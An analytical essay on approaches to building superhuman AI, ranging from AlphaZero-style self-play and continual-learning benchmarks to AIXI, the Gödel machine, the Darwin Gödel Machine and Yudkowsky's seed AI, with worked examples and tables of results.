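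Sutton now considers continual deep learning, which he identifies with step 2, almost the most important step, because it would let an agent keep its model of the world up to date. He hopes to have a much better method in the next couple of years. The plan covered the 5 to 10 years after 2022, so by his account one of its earliest steps was still unfinished four years in, although the plan allows researchers to work on the steps out of order. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new language model from scratch to use the new algorithms, and he expects performance to get worse before it gets better. He thinks the big laboratories are too committed to their products to accept that.

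Sutton treats animals as an inspiration, not a constraint. He argues that nobody can teach a child to say "Paris" by showing it how to move each muscle, so even a pupil in school has to work out much of the answer alone. When his interviewers objected that squirrels can't prove theorems, he replied that people differ from other animals only in degree, though language and culture give them big advantages. Alfred Lin, one of the interviewers, pointed out that human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, while human knowledge has grown enormously. If culture accounts for most of the difference between a squirrel and an engineer, an agent that learns like an animal would still have to absorb human knowledge to become an engineer quickly. Javed agrees that agents should learn from human culture, as part of their experience.

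Sutton and Javed also disagree with part of Patel's picture. Sutton expects people to copy trained robots and let the copies keep learning, so few would start from scratch. But he imagines many minds that share a single design, and Javed argues that one system could never learn everything, because the world always contains more to learn than any agent can hold. This is a good argument against omniscience, but Patel's picture requires only that one system can hold the skills of every occupation, and Javed gives no reason to think that this is too much for a large network.

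### Karpathy's ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks that animals may be the wrong model for AI. *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026) summarises his example of the zebra, which can walk soon after birth. It can't have learned this by reinforcement so quickly, so evolution must have somehow encoded the ability in its DNA. Developers train AI models to imitate what people have put on the internet rather than by running evolution, and Karpathy says in a passage quoted by Willison that they are therefore building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals. He sees these as a different kind of intelligence, with a different starting point.

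The zebra is a good objection to Turing's notebook, since an animal's brain evidently has a lot written in it at birth. It is a weaker objection to Sutton, who says there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge and wants an agent that keeps learning, whatever knowledge it starts with. Karpathy agrees that models lack continual learning, and Willison quotes him listing it among the gaps that would take about a decade to close. Karpathy would also like to make the ghosts more like animals over time. He and Sutton therefore agree on much of the goal, but Karpathy would start with a model trained on human text and Sutton with an agent that learns from its own experience.

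Karpathy's point about evolution also allows for a substitute for evolution. Turing expected an experimenter to take evolution's place, and developers can now automate some of the experimenter's work. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026) describes ALMA, in which a "meta agent" based on GPT-5 writes a memory system for other agents. In each of 11 rounds, ALMA samples up to five earlier designs from an archive, and the meta agent proposes, builds and tests new ones. This search is much narrower than evolution because it changes how an agent stores and uses its experience, while evolution had to produce the learner as well.

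### Continual learning in 2026

Most current agents learn from experience by keeping notes. Their weights stay fixed, and their harness, the software around the model, stores memories and instructions. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests how well such agents do on a series of related jobs. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels, and an agent has to pass each level to reach the next. In one task, a chip team uses an old processor design. The agent finds which later bug fixes affect the team's chips, measures one of the bugs, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks its security and then writes a notice for customers. The later levels draw on what the agent found in the earlier ones.

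The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness twice each. In the first run, the agent had one attempt at each level. In the second, an agent that failed a level learned which broad category of requirement it had missed and could try once more. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 42.2 per cent of the levels in the first run. In the second run it passed 47.7 per cent and completed 28 of the 120 tasks. The median combination passed the first level of 62.5 per cent of tasks in the second run but completed only 8.3 per cent of tasks.

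The scoring explains much of this steep fall, which looks like a failure to learn. One failure ends a task, and all the remaining levels count as failures too. In its second run, Opus 5 passed 103 first levels, then 66 per cent of the second levels it reached, 69 per cent of the third, 85 per cent of the fourth and 70 per cent of the fifth. These rates don't decline steadily after the second level, but they aren't evidence of learning either, since the tasks that an agent is still working on at level four are probably the ones it finds easier.

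The standard for passing is also strict, because an agent must meet every requirement in a level, and levels have about 27 on average. An agent with an independent 98 per cent chance of meeting each requirement would pass only 58 per cent of levels with 27 requirements. The AI grader agreed with human judgements on 96.9 per cent of requirements in a sample. If its disagreements were spread randomly, more than half of the levels would contain at least one, so the scores could be quite inaccurate.

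The harness made a large difference. With the same six models, the Hermes-Agent harness averaged 28.2 per cent in the second run and the OpenClaw harness averaged 16.8 per cent. Better use of memory may explain part of the gap, but harnesses also differ in how they carry out the work. The gain between the two runs doesn't measure lasting learning either, because it combines the effect of a hint with that of a second try. The researchers say lasting learning could be measured by running the same agent on the same tasks, but resetting its memory to the starting state before each one. If the agent did just as well with the resets, the notes it had carried from task to task would not have helped it.

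## Learning without human examples

Agents that learn only from their own experience have been most successful in games. The main precedent for training AI without human data is a series of game-playing programs that DeepMind built between 2015 and 2019, which needed less and less human input.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo used two neural networks, a policy network and a value network. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict the moves of human experts and then improved it by reinforcement learning. The value network learned to predict who would win when the policy network played against itself. During a game, AlphaGo searched ahead, using the policy network to pick out promising moves and the value network to help judge the positions they led to. One version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and a later one beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles,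 in March 2016.

DeepMind then removed the human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explained that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable for some problems. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, add that even reliable expert data may limit how good a system can get. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, knew only the rules of Go. It learned by repeating a loop:

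1. The program starts with one network, whose weights are random. For any board position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. The simulations favour moves that have led to good positions so far, as well as moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.
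3. The program counts how often the simulations tried each move, turns the counts into probabilities and uses them to choose a move.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to those from the search, and its estimates get closer to the actual results.
6. The adjusted network guides the next round of games, starting again from step 2.

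Training minimises this quantity:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here z is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's estimate of it. The search's move probabilities are π and the network's are p. The last term penalises large values of the network's weights, θ, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

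Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search runs 200, 1,200 and 200 simulations on them. The search's probabilities are then 0.125, 0.75 and 0.125, so it gives by far the most weight to the move that the network ranked second. The middle term is 1.19 and would fall to 0.74 if the network matched the search exactly. If the network estimated the result at 0.2 and the player won, the first term would add 0.64.

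The loop works because the network plays much better with search than without it. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when it always played the move its network rated most probable. Training teaches the network to guess immediately what the search took 1,600 simulations to find, so the next search starts from a better guess. Finished games also correct the network's mistakes, because the rules determine the winner regardless of what the network predicted.

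AlphaGo Zero's first training run took about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program surpassed the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version in a match by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, took about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, a version that had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals, by 89 games to 11.

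After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner. It later discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer new ones. But it learned ladders, a pattern of captures that people learn early, only late in training. So it surpassed human players without learning the game in the order people do.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied a more general version of the method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Their program, AlphaZero, used the same network design and almost the same settings for all three. It took four hours of training to surpass Stockfish, a champion chess program, less than two to surpass the shogi champion Elmo, and eight to surpass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. DeepMind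 used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, so one chip would have needed more than two years to generate those from the four hours of chess training.

| Match of 100 games | Wins for the self-taught program | Draws | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero (3 days) against the AlphaGo that beat Lee | 100 | — | 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) against AlphaGo Master | 89 | — | 11 |
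| AlphaZero against Stockfish, chess | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| AlphaZero against Elmo, shogi | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaZero against AlphaGo Zero (3 days), Go | 60 | — | 40 |

The chess match may exaggerate AlphaZero's lead. Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time for difficult positions, and it had only one gigabyte of memory to store its analysis. But AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have been much better at choosing which ones to examine.

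*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong. Only the algorithm was general. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and the chess copy could not play Go.

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out what position each move would lead to. MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), used a model it had learned instead. The model turned a board or video game screen into a set of numbers, called a hidden state, and predicted how possible actions would change it. The hidden state didn't have to resemble the board, as long as it led to good plans. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman level in the board games and achieved the best results at the time on a set of Atari video games. Its search didn't need the rules programmed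 in, but it still had to practise on the real games.

### How much the human games mattered

*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin's announcement of Sequoia Capital's investment in Silver's company, credits the removal of human data with raising the Go program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. DeepMind's figures suggest that most of the gain had other causes.

The AlphaGo that beat Lee had a rating of 3,739, AlphaGo Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Master used essentially the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but with human data and hand-designed features. Of the 1,446 points between the version that beat Lee and AlphaGo Zero, 1,119 were already present in Master. Removing human data could explain the other 327, though removing the hand-designed features may account for some of them. In separate tests, Silver and colleagues found that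 a newer type of network added more than 600 points and that combining the two networks into one added about 600 more.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design only to predict the moves of human experts. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. The comparison shows that self-play beats imitation in Go, but the human-trained network had no self-play afterwards, so the result doesn't show that developers should avoid imitation as a first step.

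AlphaGo Master is the better test of that, and it far exceeded human level despite starting from human games. If those games held it back, they did so by a few hundred rating points, at a level no person could reach. This is weak evidence against starting with human data for a developer who only wants to exceed people. Better network design helped much more, which is some encouragement for anyone seeking a purpose-built architecture.

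### Conditions outside games

Self-play worked so well in board games partly because the programs could practise quickly. The first AlphaGo Zero run produced 4.9 million games, at about 19 a second. A person playing 1,000 games a year would need 4,900 years to play that many. The programs could also simulate the consequences of a move exactly, or learn to predict them, and the rules always gave a clear result.

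A well-matched opponent matters most at the start. A program that plays at random would lose every game against a champion and learn almost nothing from the results. But when two random players meet, one of them still wins, so the program gets a useful signal from its first games.

Few activities outside games meet all of these conditions.

| Field | Can a program simulate an attempt? | Is success clear? | Cost of an attempt |
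| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board games | Exactly | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Formal mathematics | Exactly | Yes, once someone has stated the problem | Low |
| Programming | Usually, by running the code | Partly, since tests can miss faults | Low |
| Drug development | Poorly | Usually, but only after trials | Years and a lot of money |
| Running a company | Hardly at all | Partly, since profit depends on many things | Months or years |

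Mathematics and programming come closest to games, and developers have made a lot of progress in both with reinforcement learning. Drug development may have a clear reward, but nobody can run five million clinical trials. A system for drug development would have to learn from far fewer attempts than AlphaGo Zero did, or use a simulator much better than any available today.

### What human examples buy

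Suppose an agent has to make 30 choices in a row, each between two options, and gets a reward only if all 30 are right. If it chooses at random, its chance of success is 1 in 2^30, so it will need about 1.07 billion tries on average, which would take 34 years at one try a second. If it has learned from human examples to make each choice correctly 90 per cent of the time, its chance is 0.9^30, or 4.2 per cent, and it will need about 24 tries on average, which would take 24 seconds at the same rate.

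The random agent also can't improve until its first success. Every failed try scores zero, whether it contained 2 correct choices or 29, so reinforcement learning has no basis for favoring the better ones.

Even incomplete examples help a lot. If people can demonstrate only the first 20 choices and the agent has to guess the last ten, it will need about 8,400 tries. But examples can also mislead the agent. If people nearly always get one of the choices wrong and the agent learns to copy them 999 times in 1,000, it will need about 21,000 tries. If it learns never to try the other option, it will never succeed. This is one way a human-data ceiling could arise, and developers can reduce the danger by making the agent occasionally try unlikely options.

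The agent could also learn without human examples if rewards came more often. With a reward after each correct choice, it would need at most two attempts per choice, or 60 in all. A series of easier tasks could also help, and self-play provides such a series automatically as the opponent improves. The case for human data is therefore strongest where rewards are rare and nobody knows how to break the task into smaller ones.

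### StarCraft and Diplomacy

The video game StarCraft II is much harder to explore than Go. A player gathers resources, builds an army and fights an opponent who is mostly out of sight, and there are about 10^26 possible actions at each step. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar on about 971,000 games between people before it started playing against itself (Vinyals et al., 2019, *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

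Imitation alone made AlphaStar better than 84 per cent of ranked human players, and reinforcement learning then took it past 99.8 per cent of them. The developers kept using human data during this stage, penalising the program for moving too far from human play and sometimes rewarding it for following a person's opening strategy. In tests without the human data, the program played much worse.

Self-play also tended to cycle through strategies. As in rock-paper-scissors, a new strategy could beat the latest version of the program but lose to an older one. DeepMind dealt with this by training a league of agents, including some whose role was to find weaknesses in the others.

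Complex video games don't always require human examples, although AlphaStar used them. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, another game with hidden information and a huge number of possible actions, learned without human games and beat the world champions in 2019. But its developers used their own knowledge of Dota to design rewards for intermediate achievements, such as collecting gold, and they limited which characters the players could choose.

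A different problem arises in the board game Diplomacy, where seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and each needs temporary allies to do well. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied a version in which players cannot talk. Their self-taught agent was superhuman in a two-player variant. They then trained an agent from scratch for the full game and found that it played in a way that was incompatible with agents that had started from human data.

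A population of self-taught cars could learn to drive on the left or on the right, and either would be safe as long as they met only one another. But they couldn't learn which side people use in France by practicing more with one another. In chess, by contrast, other players' customs can't turn a move that is good against the best possible opponent into a losing one.

A later program, Diplodocus, learned Diplomacy through self-play but with a penalty for straying too far from a model of human play. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of it had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. Human data helped because the other players were human, and using it didn't stop the program from outplaying them. Human data would also help any system that has to negotiate, teach or run a business. Such a system could learn human customs from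 text or from dealing with people, but not by itself.

### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) explain why programs like AlphaZero did not lead to general AI. Reinforcement learning mastered closed problems with one exact reward but did not extend to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. Language models could then handle a much wider range of tasks, because people had written about almost every kind. Human knowledge also reduced the need for exploration, as in the example of the 30 choices. Developers largely abandoned the older approach, and their systems could no longer discover knowledge for themselves.

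Silver and Sutton want to combine that ability with the breadth of language models. Their agents would learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. They would act on the world through computers, instruments and laboratory robots, and plan by predicting the results of their actions. Silver and Sutton think today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already powerful enough for this.

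Their most important proposal is to base rewards on the consequences of what an agent does. Many language models learn from people who rate an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. An expert might reject a cake recipe because of a strange ingredient, and the model would learn to avoid the ingredient. If people instead baked the cake, ate it and reported whether they liked it, the agent could learn that the ingredient worked. People would still provide the reward, but their ability to predict a good cake would no longer limit the agent.

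This is a good answer to the worry that human raters impose a ceiling, at least for cakes, but it is harder to apply to large goals. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent working against global warming could get a reward based on measurements of carbon dioxide. But the amount in the air depends on billions of people, so the agent would struggle to tell whether its own actions had made a difference. It would face the problem of the 30 choices again, with a lot of noise added.

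They also recognise that one fixed measurement may not capture what a user wants. An agent helping someone with fitness might have a reward that combined heart rate, sleep and steps, and the combination would change over time depending on how satisfied the user was. A small amount of human data could then direct a large amount of independent learning. The corrections would have to come often enough to stop the agent from pursuing a bad combination for long.

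Silver and Sutton accept that learning from physical experiments would be slow (the embodied bottleneck). A laboratory running one experiment a day would need more than 13,000 years to match the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days.

Silver and Sutton's best example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn "predominantly" from experience, which allows for some human examples at the start, as with AlphaProof.

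### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company has a more radical plan. Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that, without pretraining or imitation, would discover everything from basic motor skills to scientific breakthroughs "in a world built to teach it". *Current Portfolio*, a page from EQT, another investor, also says that the system will not rely on human data.

This world is probably at least partly simulated. Fast AI Jobs (2026) advertises a post at the company called *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*. In June, Stanciuc reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026) that the company would use Google's data centres and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

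According to Kahn, Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Two of its new staff, Junhyuk Oh and Wojciech Czarnecki, worked on AlphaStar, and Czarnecki also helped train teams of agents to play capture the flag in a three-dimensional video game. As of November 2026, the company doesn't appear to have published any results of its own, so outsiders can examine only its staff's earlier research, which was mostly in games.

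Huang and Lin imagine a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles. In a simulation, it would derive the laws that the programmers had put there. To discover anything new about real physics, it would need real measurements at some point. Similarly, a group of agents might invent its own language, as Huang and Lin seem to hope, but it would have to learn English from people, because English is a human convention, like which side of the road to drive on.

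Sutton and Javed think the world is far more complex than any simulator. If Ineffable relies mostly on simulations, Silver is disagreeing with his co-author Sutton on an important point.

A simulated world could still be useful if a system learned general skills in it, such as how to run an informative experiment or recover from a failed plan. People learn such skills in one setting and use them in another. AlphaZero gives little reason to expect AI systems to do the same, because each copy learned its game from scratch. It would be an encouraging early sign if a system built by Ineffable learned its tenth world much faster than its first, especially if the tenth were the real world instead of a simulation.

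### Self-taught systems since 2025

Several recent methods begin with a pretrained model, although their names suggest that they start from nothing. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was a language model already trained on a vast amount of text before it learned to reason by reinforcement learning. The "zero" refers to the absence of human reasoning examples in that later stage.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) also removes the human-made problems. One model both writes programming problems and solves them. Depending on the problem, it has to work out a program's output for a given input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to check the answers.

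The model gets a reward for writing problems at the right level of difficulty. If it solves a problem in two of eight attempts, it gets a reward of 1 − 2/8, or 0.75, for writing it. If it solves the problem every time or never, the reward is zero. This keeps the difficulty of programming problems close to the model's ability, roughly as a matched opponent does in Go.

The resulting models did better at mathematics and programming than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-made problems. But they started from Qwen2.5 models, which had already learned both subjects from human text. Average scores rose by about 6 percentage points for the model with 3 billion parameters, 10 for the one with 7 billion and 13 for the one with 14 billion. The most capable starting model gained the most, as one would expect if the method built on knowledge the models already had.

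Silver hired Oh to run reinforcement learning at Ineffable. Oh has worked on a method that needs no pretrained language model. In *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), he, Silver and their colleagues used a computer to search for a better learning rule, the procedure that turns an agent's experience into changes in its network. Researchers normally design such rules by hand.

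The method uses two loops. In the inner loop, many agents learn to play video games, and a second network, which acts as their learning rule, determines what each agent should learn from its experience. In the outer loop, training adjusts the second network so that the agents get higher scores. The best-known rule came from a search on 57 Atari games. It outperformed the hand-designed rules, including MuZero's, on those games and worked well on games not used in the search.

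The search didn't require a human-level AI researcher or any examples of human play, and it improved the learning method itself. That makes it better evidence for building superhuman AI directly than another victory in a board game. But it depended on fast games with exact scores, and on people to choose the games and design the search. It is still unknown whether a rule found this way would help an agent in a laboratory or an office, where scores are vague and each attempt is slow.

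## Designs derived from theories of ideal intelligence

Oh and his colleagues found their learning rule by automated trial and error. A designer could instead start from theory, working out what the best possible agent would do and then building the closest approximation that a real computer can run. Because the best agent is defined without reference to people, this is the purest form of aiming directly at superhuman general intelligence.

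### AIXI

The best-known definition is Hutter's AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on the measure he devised with Legg. AIXI begins with no knowledge of its environment except that some computer program could generate it. It then works as follows:

1. It treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the world. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and gives the observations and rewards that follow.
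2. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving it with every extra bit, as in Legg and Hutter's measure.
3. After every observation and reward, it discards the programs that would have produced something else.
4. It uses the remaining programs to predict the rewards that each action could lead to, takes the action with the highest expected total, and returns to step 3.

Suppose an agent has two levers and only three programs could describe its environment. The first program is 10 bits long, and in it the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever never gives any. The second is 11 bits long, and only the right lever gives a reward. The third is 13 bits long, and only the left lever gives a reward, but not on the first press. The agent presses left and gets nothing, which rules out the first program. The second program is two bits shorter than the third and so has four times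 the weight. The agent therefore gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent and presses right.

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give AIXI's choice of action at time t in one line:

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} \left[r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m}\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_{t+m}) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

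In the formula, q is a program, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, U is the computer that runs it, and a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all the programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, followed by one particular future. The square brackets contain the total reward in that future, up to m steps ahead. Further left, the sums average over what the environment might do, and each "max" picks the agent's best action at that point.

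AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.5, and a new lever has a 40 per cent chance of giving 1 every time and a 60 per cent chance of never giving anything. With one press left, the agent should use the safe lever. With ten presses left, the safe lever is worth 5 in total. Trying the new lever first, and going back if it fails, is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9 × 0.5, or 6.7, so AIXI would try it.

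Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Other agents can do better in a single environment. For example, a machine that could only press the right-hand lever would beat AIXI wherever that lever gives the reward, because AIXI may waste presses finding out which lever to press.

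AIXI's total prediction error as it learns is also limited. If the shortest program for the true environment has K bits, the squared errors in AIXI's predicted probabilities add up to at most K × ln 2 on average, however long it runs. If K is 1,000, the limit is about 693, or an average of less than 0.001 per step over a million steps.

No computer can run AIXI, because step 3 requires knowing what every program will output. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. Hutter also defined a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a fixed time. But even with a length limit of 1,000 bits, about 125 letters of text, the computer would have to run around 10^301 programs before each action.

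### An approximation that runs

Veness, Hutter, David Silver and colleagues built the first practical agent derived directly from AIXI. Their agent considers only rules that predict the next bit of its experience from the most recent bits (at most 32 to 96, depending on the task), rather than every program. An efficient method called context tree weighting combines a huge number of these rules and gives more weight to simpler ones. The agent simulates a sample of possible futures instead of examining them all, and concentrates on the most promising, as AlphaGo later did.

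The researchers tested the agent on nine tasks without giving it the rules. It got close to the best possible performance on eight.

| Task | What made it difficult | Steps of experience for near-optimal results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maze with four cells in a row | Every cell looks the same | 5,000 |
| Cheese maze | Different cells can look the same | 2,500 |
| Tiger | The agent has to guess which door hides a tiger | 25,000 |
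| Extended tiger | The agent also has to sit to listen and stand to open a door | 50,000 |
| Grid of 16 cells | Every cell looks the same | 25,000 |
| Tic-tac-toe | The opponent moves at random | 500,000 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | The opponent has one predictable habit | 10,000 |
| Poker with three cards | The opponent plays an optimal strategy | 5 million |
| Pacman with a restricted view | About 10^60 possible states | Not reached |

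In the tiger task, the reward is 10 for opening the right door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. Listening correctly indicates the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. If the agent listens once and then opens the door that seems safe, the expected reward for opening it is −6.5. If the agent hears the tiger on the same side twice, it can be 97 per cent sure where the tiger is, and the expected reward for opening the other door is about 6.7. The agent had to discover all this from its rewards, including that listening was useful.

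In Pacman, the agent saw only the walls around it and a few clues about nearby food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are worth catching. Its score was still rising with more experience and more search.

These results show that the theory can guide the design of a working agent, but the agent lost most of AIXI's generality. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound, because it would need an enormous set of rules and far too much experience. They also had to make it try random actions, because calculating the value of exploring, as AIXI does, took too much computation. MuZero later also combined a learned model with a search through possible futures, but its model was a neural network, which could handle video game screens.

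Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which explains the limits of engines but not how to build a modern one. They acknowledge that AIXI has not been the main influence on recent AI.

### The Gödel machine

AIXI also can't improve its own design. It is uncomputable but considers only computable hypotheses, so none of them can describe a world that contains AIXI. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a different kind of ideal agent, which can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites.

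The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world, and can be quite poor at it, while the other searches for proofs. The machine also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and its goal. The second program looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now would achieve more of the goal than continuing with the current code. If it finds both, the machine switches.

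If the machine carries on as before, it keeps looking for a better rewrite. Suppose a rewrite would make the machine 5 per cent faster but delete its proof searcher. The machine would adopt it only if it could prove that the extra speed was worth more than all the improvements it might have found later. Schmidhuber therefore describes each rewrite the machine adopts as globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent.

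Some proofs would be easy, because the machine only has to show that a change is better than no change, not calculate exactly how useful it is. If a rewrite doubled the speed of a subroutine and took a moment to install, a short proof might be enough.

But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic has true statements it can't prove. So even with unlimited computing, the machine would ignore some useful rewrites. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either when no proof exists. This reply is weak because people often make improvements without proving they will work. For example, DeepMind's researchers tried a newer type of network in their Go program without proof that it would help, and measured a gain of more than 600 rating points.

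Unprovable truths are probably a smaller problem than the difficulty of describing the world. A proof that a rewrite will help a household robot needs axioms about households. Schmidhuber allows these axioms to be probabilistic, so the proof only has to show that the rewrite helps on average. But someone still has to write the axioms, and the machine has to find the proof in the time available. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give an example from programming. A new testing tool that helps a coding agent in one set-up can confuse it in another. Whether the tool helps depends on how developers trained the underlying model, and nobody knows how to derive the tool's effect from axioms.

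### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proofs with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which consists of a pretrained language model and some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The system then repeats this loop:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that have scored well and those that have produced few new versions so far.
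2. The agent reads the records of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts the programming tasks and gets a score.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it did worse than its parent.

Keeping the weaker agents in an archive helped. The best agent's ancestors included two that had done worse than their own parents, at the 4th and 56th of the 80 rounds. When the researchers removed the archive and always modified the latest version, one bad change made later progress harder. When they had the original agent write all the modifications, the gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents had also got better at making improvements.

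The scores below show the percentage of tasks that the first agent and the best later agent solved. SWE-bench consists of problems from real software projects, and Polyglot of exercises in several programming languages.

| Test | Language model | First agent | Best later agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as in the search | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
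| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, as in the search | 14.2 | 30.7 |

Picking the best of many agents on a small test tends to favour lucky ones. The winner solved 38.0 per cent of the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but only 30.7 per cent of the full set. The gains are still too large to be mainly luck, and some carried over to tasks that played no part in the search. The agent that did best on SWE-bench solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot, about twice the first agent's share. The models may have seen SWE-bench problems in training, but the first and last agents used the same model, so memorised answers alone wouldn't explain the difference.

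The machine left the language model unchanged but learned to view part of a file instead of the whole, to replace specific text, and to make several attempts and have a model pick the best. These changes let the model use more of the ability it already had. Zhang and colleagues accept that the model limits what the system can do. They suggest that future versions could also rewrite the model's training program, which would cost much more. Even without that, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The resulting agent matched the best open agent whose scores others had checked, but fell short of the best commercial ones.

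The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were also fixed. Some successors change this part of the design. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes *Hyperagents* as letting agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of several successors that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers, guides its search by the performance of whole lineages, so an agent with a mediocre score can be valuable if its descendants do well.

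### Seed AI

Yudkowsky had proposed a self-improving program before Schmidhuber published the Gödel machine. In 2001, and again in a book chapter published in 2007, he argued for building what he called a seed AI, a program designed to understand and improve itself. His case that it need not first match people in general runs roughly as follows:

1. Improving a program takes particular skills, mainly programming and design.
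2. Software could have large advantages in these skills. It could inspect its own code, work very fast without getting bored, and have a built-in sense for code, as people have one for sight.
3. So a program could become good at improving itself while it was still worse than people at many other things.
4. Each improvement would help it find the next, and its other abilities would grow as well.

The second step is plausible. People evolved a large visual cortex but nothing specialized for reading programs, so human programmers may be far from the best possible. But it depends on a program's intelligence being in code the program can read. In a modern neural network, most of the intelligence is in billions of weights that no engineer chose individually. Inspecting those weights doesn't reveal which ones to change, just as a complete map of a person's neurons wouldn't show that person how to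 become cleverer. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoided this problem by rewriting only the ordinary code around the network.

The fourth step could fail if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the program's ability to find them, as in the growth model of AI research. It could also fail if the program can judge its changes only by automatic tests, since better scores may not mean greater general ability.

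Another difficulty is that the first seed must program well enough to make useful changes, and in 2001 nobody knew how to write a program that could. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, a feasible version of the Gödel machine remained out of reach until agents based on language models became powerful enough. Those models learned to program from code and text that people had written.

In written discussions in 2021, Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier during the 2010s than he had expected when he debated the economist Robin Hanson. He distinguished the claim that a sufficiently capable system could improve itself all the way to superintelligence from the claim that, before that point, AI might gain a lot simply from larger models and more training.

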